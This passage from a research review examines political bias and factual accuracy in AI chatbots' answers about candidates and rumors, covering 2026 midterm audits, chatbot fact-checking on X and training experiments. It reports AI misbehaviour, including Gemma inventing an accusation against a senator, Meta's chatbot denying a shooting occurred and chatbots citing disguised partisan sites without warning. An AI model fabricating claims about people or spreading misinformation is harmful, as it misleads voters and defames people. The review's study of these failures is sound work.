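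The study is also limited because it used one answer per question, had no human graders, and counted a small unsupported detail as heavily as an invented central argument.

### Questions that assume something false

In *Polistemics* the user asks an open question, but voters often build a rumor into their question. Lachenmaier and colleagues wrote 882 loaded questions of this kind about German parties, based on 38 Wahl-O-Mat claims for the 2024 European election and the positions of four parties. They also asked direct questions to check whether a model knew each party's position.

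Seven people sorted the replies into three groups: those that rejected the false assumption, those that accepted it, and those that did neither clearly. Only rejection counted as a good result, but a reply could count as a rejection if the model admitted that it did not know. A reply that called the party's position disputed would most likely have been placed in the unclear group. The researchers considered unclear replies a problem too, because they leave the user's mistake in place.

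The direct questions are the most useful part of this design. If a model answers the loaded question badly, its answers to the direct questions help show whether it lacked the information or had it and failed to correct the user. All three models tested, GPT-4o and two small open models, had difficulty rejecting false assumptions. Results from these models are a poor guide to current systems, but the method would work equally well on current systems.

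### When only the person posting changes

The strictest comparisons keep the claim fixed. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) gave models claims that PolitiFact had already rated, asked whether they were true, and varied the description of the person posting them. In the most controlled version, four descriptions of the same person differed only in the job, for example line cook or vice president of a logistics company. Since the claim was also identical, any consistent difference in the verdict had to come from the job.

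Among the six model families tested, training made models more suspicious of people with lower-status jobs only when developers used an open method called Tülu 3. The same version of Meta's Llama developed the bias when trained with Tülu 3 but not when Meta did the training. The effect was less than one percentage point.

In October 2026, the researchers gave 800 claims to seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. None treated people with lower-status jobs more suspiciously, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly more lenient toward them. All seven treated a person more suspiciously when two of that person's earlier posts had been rated false, so they evidently processed the profile and used the part that could reasonably count as evidence.

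AlDahoul and Zaki varied the source of a claim rather than its target, so their results do not show whether models protect one party's candidates. But two of their precautions would be useful in a test that did. They changed irrelevant details, such as the star sign of the person making the claim, to see how much these alone affect a model's answers. They also mentioned the person's party only alongside politically neutral claims, because it might change how a political claim reads.

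### A swap test for rumors about candidates

An *evidence-matched swap test* could combine these methods by changing only the candidate's or party's name and keeping the evidence the same. Each item would consist of a rumor, a file of documents and a question. For the paving rumor, the candidate could be an invented council member called Pat Morgan. Half of the prompts would describe Morgan as a Democrat and half as a Republican, with everything else identical, including the question, "Did Pat Morgan vote to give the paving contract to the brother's firm?"

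The tester would prepare four versions of the file, each with a different correct verdict:

- **False:** the minutes and a recording show Morgan leaving before the vote.
- **True:** the minutes and a recording show Morgan voting for the contract.
- **Disputed:** the minutes are missing, and two council members remember the vote differently.
- **Unproven:** the file contains only the anonymous post.

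A panel with members from both parties would agree on the correct verdicts before any model saw the files. The model would answer in its own words, and graders who could not see the party label would record the model's verdict.

The main quantity to compare is how often the verdict changes when only the party changes, and which party the change helps. But this cannot be the only result. Suppose a tester uses 100 files, 25 of each kind, and runs each one twice. Three imaginary models might produce these results:

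| Model | Correct for Democrat | Correct for Republican | Verdicts that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Always says "disputed" | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Calls unproven rumors false, but only for Democrats | 75 | 100 | 25 |

The first two models both apply equal standards perfectly and differ only in the accuracy columns. The third gets 87.5% of its verdicts right overall, which might look acceptable if the tester did not also count the changes. A model would pass only if it did well on both measures.

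Some verdicts will change by chance. If ten change, and each change is equally likely to help either party, eight or more will help the same party about 11% of the time. The tester should therefore use many files and repeat each question. Repetition helped reveal one apparent double standard in The Stochastic Parrot's test, where GPT-6 Luna refused to write an email to a neighbor in seven of ten attempts for the Republican version and one of ten for the Democratic version. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as Morgan's middle initial, would show how much variation to expect when party plays no role. The tester would also need several wordings and languages, given how much both affected the results in *Clash of Languages*.

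Graders who compare only verdicts would miss some differences in treatment. A model might correctly clear both versions of Morgan but mention the brother's ownership only for the Republican. Graders should also record which facts from the file each answer includes.

The most serious weakness arises when the test uses real candidates. If a tester replaced Kamala Harris with Donald Trump in a file about a real event, the model might reject the altered version because its training data showed who was actually involved. The test would count this as a changed verdict even though the model was accurate. Even when the event is invented, some of what the model learned in training about famous politicians may be relevant to whether a rumor is plausible. Invented candidates avoid this problem, but a model that treats them fairly could still favor Trump or Harris.

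A second test, using recent rumors about real candidates, would partly solve this problem. The tester would leave the names unchanged and match rumors whose evidence the panel considers equally strong. No two real cases match exactly, so a small gap in the results would be hard to interpret. A large gap that appeared only with real names would suggest that the model was relying on something outside the files. The tester would then have to find out whether that was relevant knowledge or a political preference.

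Party labels can cause a milder version of the same problem. A rumor that a candidate wants to ban private cars is more plausible for a Green than for a conservative, so a model might have a good reason to treat the two differently when there is little evidence. Rumors about votes, contracts and unpaid taxes are safer to use in a test because they could concern a member of any party. But many campaign rumors depend on what people already believe about a party, and a test that left them out would miss the cases where a model is most likely to rely on stereotypes.

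Finally, supplying the documents leaves out the search for evidence, as OpenAI also did. A model might judge every file it is given correctly, but find the council's minutes for one candidate and only gossip for the other when it has to search for itself. To detect this, a tester could put the same documents on a mock website, among copies of the anonymous post, and have the model find them.

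## How accurate are chatbots about candidates and rumors in real use?

Several groups checked what chatbots told voters before the U.S. midterm elections of November 3, 2026. They asked mostly about how to vote and who was on the ballot, and few groups tested anything like a rumor. The most direct evidence on rumors comes from X, where people publicly ask chatbots whether a post is true.

### What did the midterm audits ask?

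*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the research group Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models in June with 15 questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and Spanish. It compared the responses with full answers compiled from official sources. In English, 71% of the responses were accurate and complete. About 16% left out something a voter would need, 6% were out of date and 6% were wrong in some other way. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. In Spanish, 55% of the responses were accurate and complete, a lower share than in English mostly because the answers left out more.

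Many of the errors concerned rules that had changed. In at least one of the two languages, every model wrongly answered that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot solely because the envelope's date was missing or incorrect, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025.

In October the Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm, tested seven chatbots for a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the results. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead voters, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and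 ChatGPT one in ten.

Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

NPR also ran its own test of five chatbots in New York, posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter. All five at first declined to recommend candidates. When the voter claimed to be in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini soon listed candidates for both the liberal and the conservative, but none did so for the independent. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to draw out a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said Claude's lists responded to the criteria in the prompts. The four chatbots treated the liberal and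 the conservative alike, but the test did not measure whether their claims about the candidates were true.

For the Washington Post article *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every U.S. county and analyzed more than 3,000 of the guides. They mainly checked whether each guide gave the right congressional district. The guides gave no district in 48% of cases and the wrong one in 22% of the remaining cases. Some guides also included races that did not exist, such as a Senate election in Missouri. The reporters traced some errors to voter-guide websites that appeared to be AI-generated. ChatGPT cited a small website when it put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district.

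Amazon responded by pausing Alexa's voter guides, and Google said its systems check election claims against trusted data. OpenAI and Anthropic cited their partnerships with Democracy Works, which compiles voting information with state and local officials. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), this information was available in ChatGPT by October 20, too late to affect the June audit.

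Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the firm Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about news and elections. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

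### Why are the error rates not comparable?

| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI (May) | News questions about elections | At least one factual error | 36% |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue (June) | Voting in ten states, in English | Incomplete, outdated or wrong | 29% |
| Washington Post (October) | Voter guides for every county | Wrong district, when the guide gave one | 22% |
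| Dewey Square Group (October) | Voting logistics | Outdated or wrong | 13.9% |

Much of the spread comes from how the error rates are defined. If de la Fuente and colleagues had ignored incomplete answers, as the Dewey Square figure does, their rate would have been 12%. If the Post's reporters had divided the number of wrong districts by all the guides, instead of only the 52% that gave a district, their rate would have fallen from 22% to about 11%. The three lowest rates in the table would then lie between 11% and 14%. This agreement is partly luck, because matching an address to a district is a different task from explaining a deadline.

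Error rates also depend on the choice of questions. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026) gives a rate of 5.1% for all the voter questions in the Dewey Square study. If that figure uses the same definition of an error, the chatbots must have done much better on the questions that were not about logistics. The June audit, in contrast, focused on harder questions, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes and past controversies, where models are most likely to go wrong. They also ran each prompt only once, so small gaps between models are weak evidence that one is more accurate than another.

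Missing answers also make error rates hard to interpret. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) presented the Post's 48% as an error rate, although it was the share of guides that gave no district. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity gave the fewest wrong districts mainly because they usually left the district out. A chatbot that declined to discuss rumors could have a low error rate for the same reason.

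Anthropic's objection to API testing also applies to the June audit, which reached five of its six models through APIs. Companies have raised this objection before. When Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported on a test that included Llama 2, a Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because the public would not use that model to ask about elections. The complaint is reasonable, but a company's own app might do either better or worse.

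It is also unclear how many voters saw such errors. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information, while Wilkins cites a Pew survey that found 8% of voters had used a chatbot for this.

### How did the models handle false claims?

The June audit's second test is closer to the problem of rumors. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote five leading questions for each state, based on false or misleading claims about subjects such as voting machines, drop boxes and noncitizen voting. The models refuted the claim in 91% of the English answers and 89% of the Spanish ones. Only 4 of the 300 English answers endorsed it. Meta's Muse Spark took no clear position in 22% of its English answers and Gemini in 18%, but no other model did so in more than 4%.

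This evidence suggests that most current models do not routinely describe well-known falsehoods as disputed. But the claims were about how elections work, and journalists had already checked many of them. The models did best on specific stories about past election fraud, which the researchers attribute to extensive media coverage. They warn that the results may not extend to claims that are new, local or little covered, and the paving rumor about A is all three.

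The test also counted refutation as the right response every time and included no true claims, so a model that denied every accusation would have scored 100%. In some cases hedging may have been correct. One leading question concerned North Carolina and ballot harvesting, which means collecting other people's ballots, and only one of the six models refuted its claim. That state's election board ordered a new congressional election in 2019 because an operative working for the Republican candidate had run an illegal ballot harvesting scheme.

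### Partisan sites that pose as local news

A chatbot asked about a voting deadline can use a government website, and in the June audit such sites made up 60% of the citations for voting questions. But few official pages address whether a candidate did something wrong. In the Dewey Square study, chatbots generally used less trustworthy sources for "attack questions", which repeat opponents' criticisms of a candidate.

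Some of those sources are partisan websites made to look like independent local newspapers. Journalists call these sites "pink slime". Politico Magazine published an audit of them by NewsGuard on September 25, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the main results. NewsGuard chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, wrote prompts about candidates and issues the sites had recently covered, and collected 168 answers from seven chatbots. The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 48.2% of the answers. ChatGPT did so most often (70.8%) and Grok least often (29.2%). The chatbots mentioned that the source was partisan in only one answer.

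NewsGuard built its prompts from stories on these sites, so the 48.2% does not estimate how often an ordinary question leads to one of them. An answer that cites one also isn't necessarily false. It is more worrying that only one of the 168 answers included a warning, because a voter who sees what looks like a local newspaper has no reason to discount it.

The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of their answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard's analysts suggest that this gap may reflect how much more often the left-leaning sites publish, rather than political bias in the chatbots. A search tool that ignored politics would return more pages from the side that had written more. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing how often chatbots cite left- and right-leaning sites that have published equal amounts about the same race. Even if the explanation is correct,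 voters would still see more material from left-leaning sites.

*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that less than two weeks before the election, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. At the top of its answer, ChatGPT credited Sean McCann, a Democrat, with the "most detailed published affordability plan" and cited a website called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. It belongs to a group of 37 sites that promote mostly Democrats, and NPR could not find out who runs them. McCann's plan may have been the most detailed, but ChatGPT's source for that claim amounted to an advertisement.

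According to Huo, Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so a company can reduce the problem by changing how its search selects sources. Campaigns are adapting too. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes research that a Democratic-aligned firm commissioned on how voters use chatbots to learn about candidates.

### Fact-checking by Grok and Perplexity

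On X, anyone can reply to a post, tag Grok or Perplexity and ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 such requests in English from February to September 2025. The requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and were mainly about politics, economics and current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans.

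In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and Perplexity's agreed 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so Grok was not necessarily wrong when it disagreed with them. Versions of Grok accessed through the API matched the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, so in this case API testing made the model look better than the public product.

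*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites different figures from the same study, probably from a later version. By those figures, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9% of ratings for 188 posts, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 59.3%.

When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other false. If those posts were clearly true or false, one bot must have been wrong each time, so at least 6.8% of the two bots' verdicts on shared posts were wrong. Any posts that both bots got wrong would add to that. Because Republicans tend to ask Grok and Democrats tend to ask Perplexity, some of these disagreements may leave the two parties' supporters with opposite answers about the same post.

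In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that chatbot fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Participants' responses divided along party lines when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. But Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and concluded that Grok's replies rarely reached anyone beyond the user who had asked.

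Wack and Warren studied what happens when people doubt something true, using 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Among the posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. To check these verdicts, they had a Perplexity model with web search judge a sample of the same posts. When that model reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. A bot that called every questioned post false would therefore be wrong about half the time.

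Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20% of the posts it answered about. Perplexity could resolve 167 of the mixed cases in the sample, and it judged the central claim accurate in 100. Some of Grok's mixed verdicts may therefore have resembled the disputed answer about A. Readers would have had trouble checking this, because only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link.

### Do lower ratings for Republicans' posts show bias?

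Renault and colleagues also found that both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. The gap matches earlier results from professional fact-checkers and the politically mixed volunteers of Community Notes. We can't tell from this gap alone whether the bots are biased, because an accurate bot and a biased one could produce the same totals.

Someone who sees only a chatbot's ratings can't tell whether they are accurate. Suppose a bot rates 100 posts from each party and calls 60 of the Republicans' posts and 40 of the Democrats' posts false. If exactly those posts are false, the bot made no errors. But if 50 posts from each party are false, it might have called ten true posts by Republicans false and missed ten false posts by Democrats.

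Researchers could separate them by comparing each rating with an independent verdict and counting the errors for each party. The sample of 100 posts is too small for this. With 50 posts from each party, the margin of error on the difference in agreement would be about 20 percentage points, enough to hide a substantial bias. The verdicts would also have to come from people both parties trust.

The comparison also depends on which posts users chose to question. If they asked about Republicans' posts mainly when those posts looked doubtful, but about Democrats' posts for a wider range of reasons, the ratings would differ even if both parties' posts were equally accurate overall.

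Two companies' bots show the same gap, so one company's politics is less likely to explain it, particularly since Forum AI found that Grok's biased answers leaned mostly right. However, both models probably learned from much of the same text and could share its biases. Like the counts of Community Notes, these ratings concern who wrote a post, so they do not show which candidates the corrections helped.

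### What caused errors about individual politicians?

Google's AI Mode gave outdated information in the Post's test, answering that Representative Steny Hoyer, a Maryland Democrat, was facing a Republican challenger. Hoyer had announced in January that he would retire, and the candidates were Chris Chaffee, a Republican, and Adrian Boafo, a Democrat. Hoyer had held the seat for decades, so far more web pages connect it with him than with either candidate. Such errors probably favor well-known incumbents of any party over newcomers.

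In an answer about Wyoming, Claude wrote "Here's what I can confirm" and then listed a U.S. Senate race between Curt Meier, a Republican, and Ana Cordova, a Democrat. Both were real candidates, but Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. AlgorithmWatch found a similar problem before German state elections, when older GPT models mixed information about candidates with facts about other people of the same name. City council members are vulnerable to this kind of error because there may be little reliable text about them to contradict it.

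Sometimes a model invents an accusation. In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained to Google about Gemma, a model the company offers to developers. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma described an accusation nobody had made and supplied links that did not support it. Google withdrew the model from its AI Studio website and said it had not intended Gemma for factual questions. Blackburn saw the answer as part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. One fabricated story cannot establish such a pattern, but researchers could test for it by asking the same question about many politicians from both parties.

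Chatbots can also give false answers about events they have been told not to discuss. After a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, Meta instructed its chatbot not to answer questions about the shooting, because the event was too recent for its training data and early news reports often conflict. The chatbot sometimes answered anyway, and it told some users that the shooting had never happened. Meta denied that political bias was the cause. The chatbot would probably have made the same error if Trump's opponent had been shot, but only Trump had been, so the error concerned only one candidate.

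## Does training for truth tilt a model, and does training for balance cost truth?

Audits of finished chatbots cannot show which part of the training caused an error or a political lean. To find out, researchers have to train a model for either truth or balance and then measure the other. At least one team has trained models for truth and measured their politics. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether training a model for balance makes it less accurate on claims about candidates.

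### Training on facts and testing on politics

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. A reward model scores text, and developers use the scores to train a chatbot to write text that scores highly. If a reward model scores one party's statements higher, the chatbot may pick up the same lean.

The researchers tried to build reward models that rewarded only truth. They started with three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, with the largest more than forty times as big as the smallest. They trained separate copies of each on four collections of true and false statements: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions written to draw out false answers, and about 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by AI models. Each copy learned to score the true statement above the false one.

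Political material in these collections could have distorted the results, so the researchers searched for political keywords, read the matches and removed the political ones. They found political content in about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others. One example was a question about the main cause of recent global warming.

They then had the reward models score TwinViews, a set of 13,855 pairs of political statements that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for police reform to address systemic racism, and the right-leaning one calls for giving the police more power. The left-leaning statements got a higher average score in eleven of the twelve combinations of three model sizes and four collections, and the gap usually grew with model size.

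Three reward models that other developers had trained on people's ratings of answers also leaned left. Ordinary training therefore produces this lean too, and training only on facts did not remove it.

### Why would science questions favor one party?

The simplest explanation, that left-leaning statements fit the facts better, probably doesn't account for most of the fact-trained models' left lean. If it did, the gap should be largest where the parties disagree about evidence, as they do on climate change. When Fulay and colleagues broke the scores down by topic, these models favored the left by about 0.23 points on labor unions but only 0.07 on climate change, and they favored the right by 0.15 on the death penalty. No fact in a science quiz settles whether unions are good or executions are wrong. Some pairs do include predictions, such as that clean energy will create jobs, so facts could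 explain part of the lean.

Leftover political content probably didn't cause the lean either. A keyword search can miss some of it, but GPT-3.5 also found very little in a check of 1,000 examples from each collection. A few missed examples would be unlikely to produce the same lean in four unrelated collections.

Style is harder to rule out as an explanation. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain more words like "not", for example, a model could learn to score negation lower and therefore score right-leaning statements lower too. The researchers tested this with a much simpler model that could only use sequences of up to three words. It showed the same lean on the AI-written facts, so style may well explain that part of the result. On the other three collections, its scores had no clear relation to the larger models' scores, but such a simple model would miss differences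 in tone.

The TwinViews pairs may be uneven, since one AI model wrote both sides. A second model labeled the statements, giving the left-leaning ones an average 81% probability of being liberal but the right-leaning ones an average of only 65% for being conservative. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that LGBTQ people should have the same rights as other citizens, while the right-leaning one includes the accusation that LGBTQ rights "undermine traditional values". A reward model might score the first higher because it states a familiar principle and makes no accusation. Having writers from each party write their own side's statements would test this.

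Another possible explanation is the text Pythia learned from before this training. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three families of open models, including Pythia. Most documents were not political, but in Pythia's data 4.5% leaned left and 1.8% leaned right, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. Every dataset they examined leaned left, with left-to-right ratios from 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data also correlated strongly (0.88) with the models' positions.

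If this explanation is right, a model trained to reward true statements may instead learn to reward text that resembles the reliable text it has seen, more of which may have leaned left. It would also help explain why larger models leaned further, since they retain more of their training text. But eight issues are a small sample for a correlation. Fulay and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models leaned right before post-training and moved left during it, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the lean was there from the start.

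A useful control would be to train the same models to prefer false statements. If truth causes the lean, the lean should then reverse. If it comes from Pythia's earlier training or from the way GPT-3.5 wrote the pairs, it should remain. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether training for truth produces more political lean than training for anything else would, and their study seems to have no published replication or rebuttal. Phan and colleagues go further than the experiment supports when they cite it as evidence that truthfulness training "itself induces left-leaning bias" and that developers need to correct for it afterwards.

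We can also learn little about rumors from this result, because the pairs contain opinions. None of the twelve combinations was tested on a rumor, such as a claim that a council member voted on a contract. A reward model that scores a left-wing opinion above a right-wing one might also still score a balanced answer above both.

### Are arguments for one side less accurate?

A large experiment by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, published in Nature in December 2025, measured accuracy on claims about candidates. More than 2,300 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The researchers told the chatbots to be respectful and stick to facts. They later ran similar experiments around national elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118.

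The researchers then checked thousands of the chatbots' statements using an AI model they had validated with professional fact-checkers, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Most were accurate. But in all three countries, and with different language models, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the pro-Trump chatbot "made way more inaccurate claims".

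Vargiu and Nai, who were not part of the study, suggest that the gap reflects imbalances in what the models "know". The models may have seen fewer accurate arguments for right-leaning candidates and invented claims to fill the gaps, which would fit the counts by Ceron and colleagues. Or they may have seen plenty of arguments for those candidates, many of them inaccurate, and repeated them. This second explanation is plausible because studies of social media found that conservatives in several countries shared more links to low-quality news sites. The model that did the checking may also have judged right-leaning claims more strictly, although the validation makes a large error of this kind less likely.

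Whatever the cause, the result is a problem for even-handedness tests that reward equally good arguments for both sides. A model with fewer true points to offer for one candidate can either write a weaker argument and lose marks or fill the gap with doubtful claims.

But the chatbots in this experiment were campaigning, and participants were told the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A voter who asks whether A voted on the paving contract has not asked for an argument for either side. The accuracy gap might be smaller or absent for such questions, but the experiment did not test them.

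### What remains inside a balanced model

Training can make a model's answers balanced without removing the political information it uses to write them. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

A language model represents text as a long list of numbers. Using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, Tam had earlier found a pattern in these numbers that distinguishes the parties. If one tweet were drawn at random from each party, a score based on this pattern would rank the two correctly about 93.5% of the time. That score came from the post-trained model, so training for balanced answers had not erased the difference.

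Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the post-trained version gave a neutral description of the proposal. The range of party scores also narrowed, from 1.75 points in the base model to 0.40 after post-training.

Tam also added specific political patterns to the numbers while the models were writing. With a pattern linked to attacks on Joe Biden, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the post-trained version still described their purpose. But earlier research on the same post-trained model had shown that amplifying the overall party pattern could reverse its positions and make it invent political authorities. Tam concludes that the neutrality is real but fragile, and worries that a model could pick up a user's party during a long conversation and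 start writing to suit that party.

Tam takes the equal shift in the party score across both versions as a sign that the underlying structure survived. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because adding a fixed pattern to a list of numbers changes the score by the same amount in any model. The score's success on the post-trained model is better evidence. The study is also limited to one small model, which Meta released in 2024.

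AlDahoul and Zaki found something similar inside another open model, OLMo-2. They could detect the poster's job almost perfectly at every stage of training. A lower-status job nudged the base model toward calling a claim true, but nudged the post-trained model toward calling it false. The reversal appeared when the developers trained the model on example conversations.

A model needs information about parties to explain their positions, so retaining it isn't necessarily bad. The risk is that training on one kind of question changes how the model uses this information on another. A model that gives balanced answers about Medicare might still let a candidate's party influence its verdict on a rumor. It might also use the balanced format for questions that have a settled answer. Tam's sentences included one about evolution by natural selection, where a balanced answer would be a mistake, but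 the study did not score the answers for accuracy.

### Has anyone measured what balance training does to accuracy?

Phan and colleagues tested the same model before and after training it for political balance, which could have shown whether the training made it less accurate. But none of their tests checked facts.

One of those tests measured how the model valued the lives of different groups of people, and its results give some reason to expect side effects. Before the training, the model valued the lives of every non-white group much less than those of white people. Afterwards the values were much closer to equal, even though the training had rewarded only helpful and balanced answers on political topics. If training on about 1,000 prompts can change that, it could also change how the model handles rumors, for better or worse.

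Companies' own reports don't settle the question either, because many things besides balance training change between one release and the next.

In the nearest evidence on political claims, AlDahoul and Zaki measured how well six families of models separated true from false claims before and after post-training, and all six improved. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the gap between its scores for false and true claims rose from 0.85 to 1.27 with Meta's post-training and to 1.40 with a different method. Post-training therefore doesn't generally make models worse at judging political claims. But it has many aims besides balance, so gains from other parts of it could hide a loss from balance training. The models also had to answer "true" or "false" and couldn't call a claim disputed, so if balance training mainly makes models evasive, this test would not detect it.

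Vargiu and Nai also describe a less reassuring study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which nearly 77,000 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. The settings that made models most persuasive also made them less accurate, and the models that gave the most information were the most convincing and the most prone to error. Phan and colleagues did not train their model to persuade, but rewarding specific evidence that the grader does not verify could encourage the same kind of error.

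### The experiment that is missing

One experiment could test both whether truth training changes a model's political lean and whether balance training changes its accuracy. Researchers would compare four copies of the same model. They would train one for truth, one for political balance and one for both. The fourth would get the same amount of training on unrelated requests, to show what extra training does by itself.

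A fifth copy would be worth adding, trained for balance by a grader that can see the evidence and gives no reward for false or evasive answers to settled questions. If ordinary balance training reduced accuracy and this training did not, the problem would be the grader rather than the goal of balance.

All the copies would then judge the same rumors from supplied evidence, as in the evidence-matched swap test. Researchers should report the results separately for refuted, confirmed and unresolved rumors, because an overall accuracy score can hide a serious change. In this invented example, there are 100 rumors of each kind:

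| Rumors | Correct with unrelated training | Correct with balance training |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted by the evidence | 90 | 80 |
| Confirmed by the evidence | 90 | 80 |
| Unresolved | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 240 of 300 | 240 of 300 |

Both copies are right 80% of the time, but the balance-trained copy gets 20 more of the settled rumors wrong and makes up for it by being more cautious about the unresolved ones. Researchers should also report which party each error helps. If balance training mostly weakened corrections that help one party, it would have created a new political bias.

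The test would need many rumors. Suppose that, across all the settled rumors in the test, balance training turns a right answer wrong on 5% and a wrong answer right on 2%. With 100 rumors, that is five changes for the worse and two for the better. If each change were equally likely to go either way, at least five of the seven would be for the worse about 23% of the time. With 1,000 rumors, the same rates give 50 changes for the worse and 20 for the better, and a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

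Training the copies several times would also guard against mistaking chance variation between runs for an effect of the training. AlDahoul and Zaki found that post-training shifted models' reactions even to irrelevant details, so they only counted an effect if it was larger than those shifts. A small loss of accuracy that appeared in one run but not the next would not be a result of training for balance.

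The training would take little computing at this scale. Fulay and colleagues estimated that all their runs took about 20 hours on one type of graphics processor, and Phan and colleagues used a model that anyone can download. Assembling the rumors would take much more work, particularly finding enough true ones about both parties' candidates and getting people from both parties to agree on what the evidence shows.

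## Should a model enforce symmetry or follow the evidence?

Experiments could show how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained for balance, but developers would still have to decide whether to accept the loss and what kind of balance to seek. The five main options are to give both candidates equal outcomes, to follow the evidence alone, to apply equal standards and accept unequal results, to give answers that both sides approve of, and to decline to answer.

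Fisher and colleagues argue that a model can't be fully neutral, because a moderate answer is also a political position, doing nothing favors whichever side is already stronger, and the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality and rate each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, but none does well on all five.

Four of the eight approaches apply to single answers. A model can refuse, avoid the question, present every reasonable view, or label a slanted answer as slanted. Three apply to a whole system, which can treat all users and topics alike, mirror each user's politics, or disclose its own leanings. The last relies on a market of chatbots with different biases, which does little for a voter who asks only one.

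Most of these techniques suit questions of opinion. When the researchers tested chatbots on 44 questions about voting, they wanted plain answers without balance. They also warn that a neutral model might have to include misinformation, because the material on each side can differ in quality.

### Neutral in aim, effect or treatment?

Political philosophers have long argued about what it means for a state to be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, compares three versions:

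- **Neutrality of aim.** The state does not adopt a policy in order to make one way of life more or less successful.
- **Neutrality of effect.** The state's policies do not make one way of life more successful than its rivals, unless the state makes up the difference.
- **Neutrality of treatment.** The state's policies accommodate every way of life equally, even if some then do better than others.

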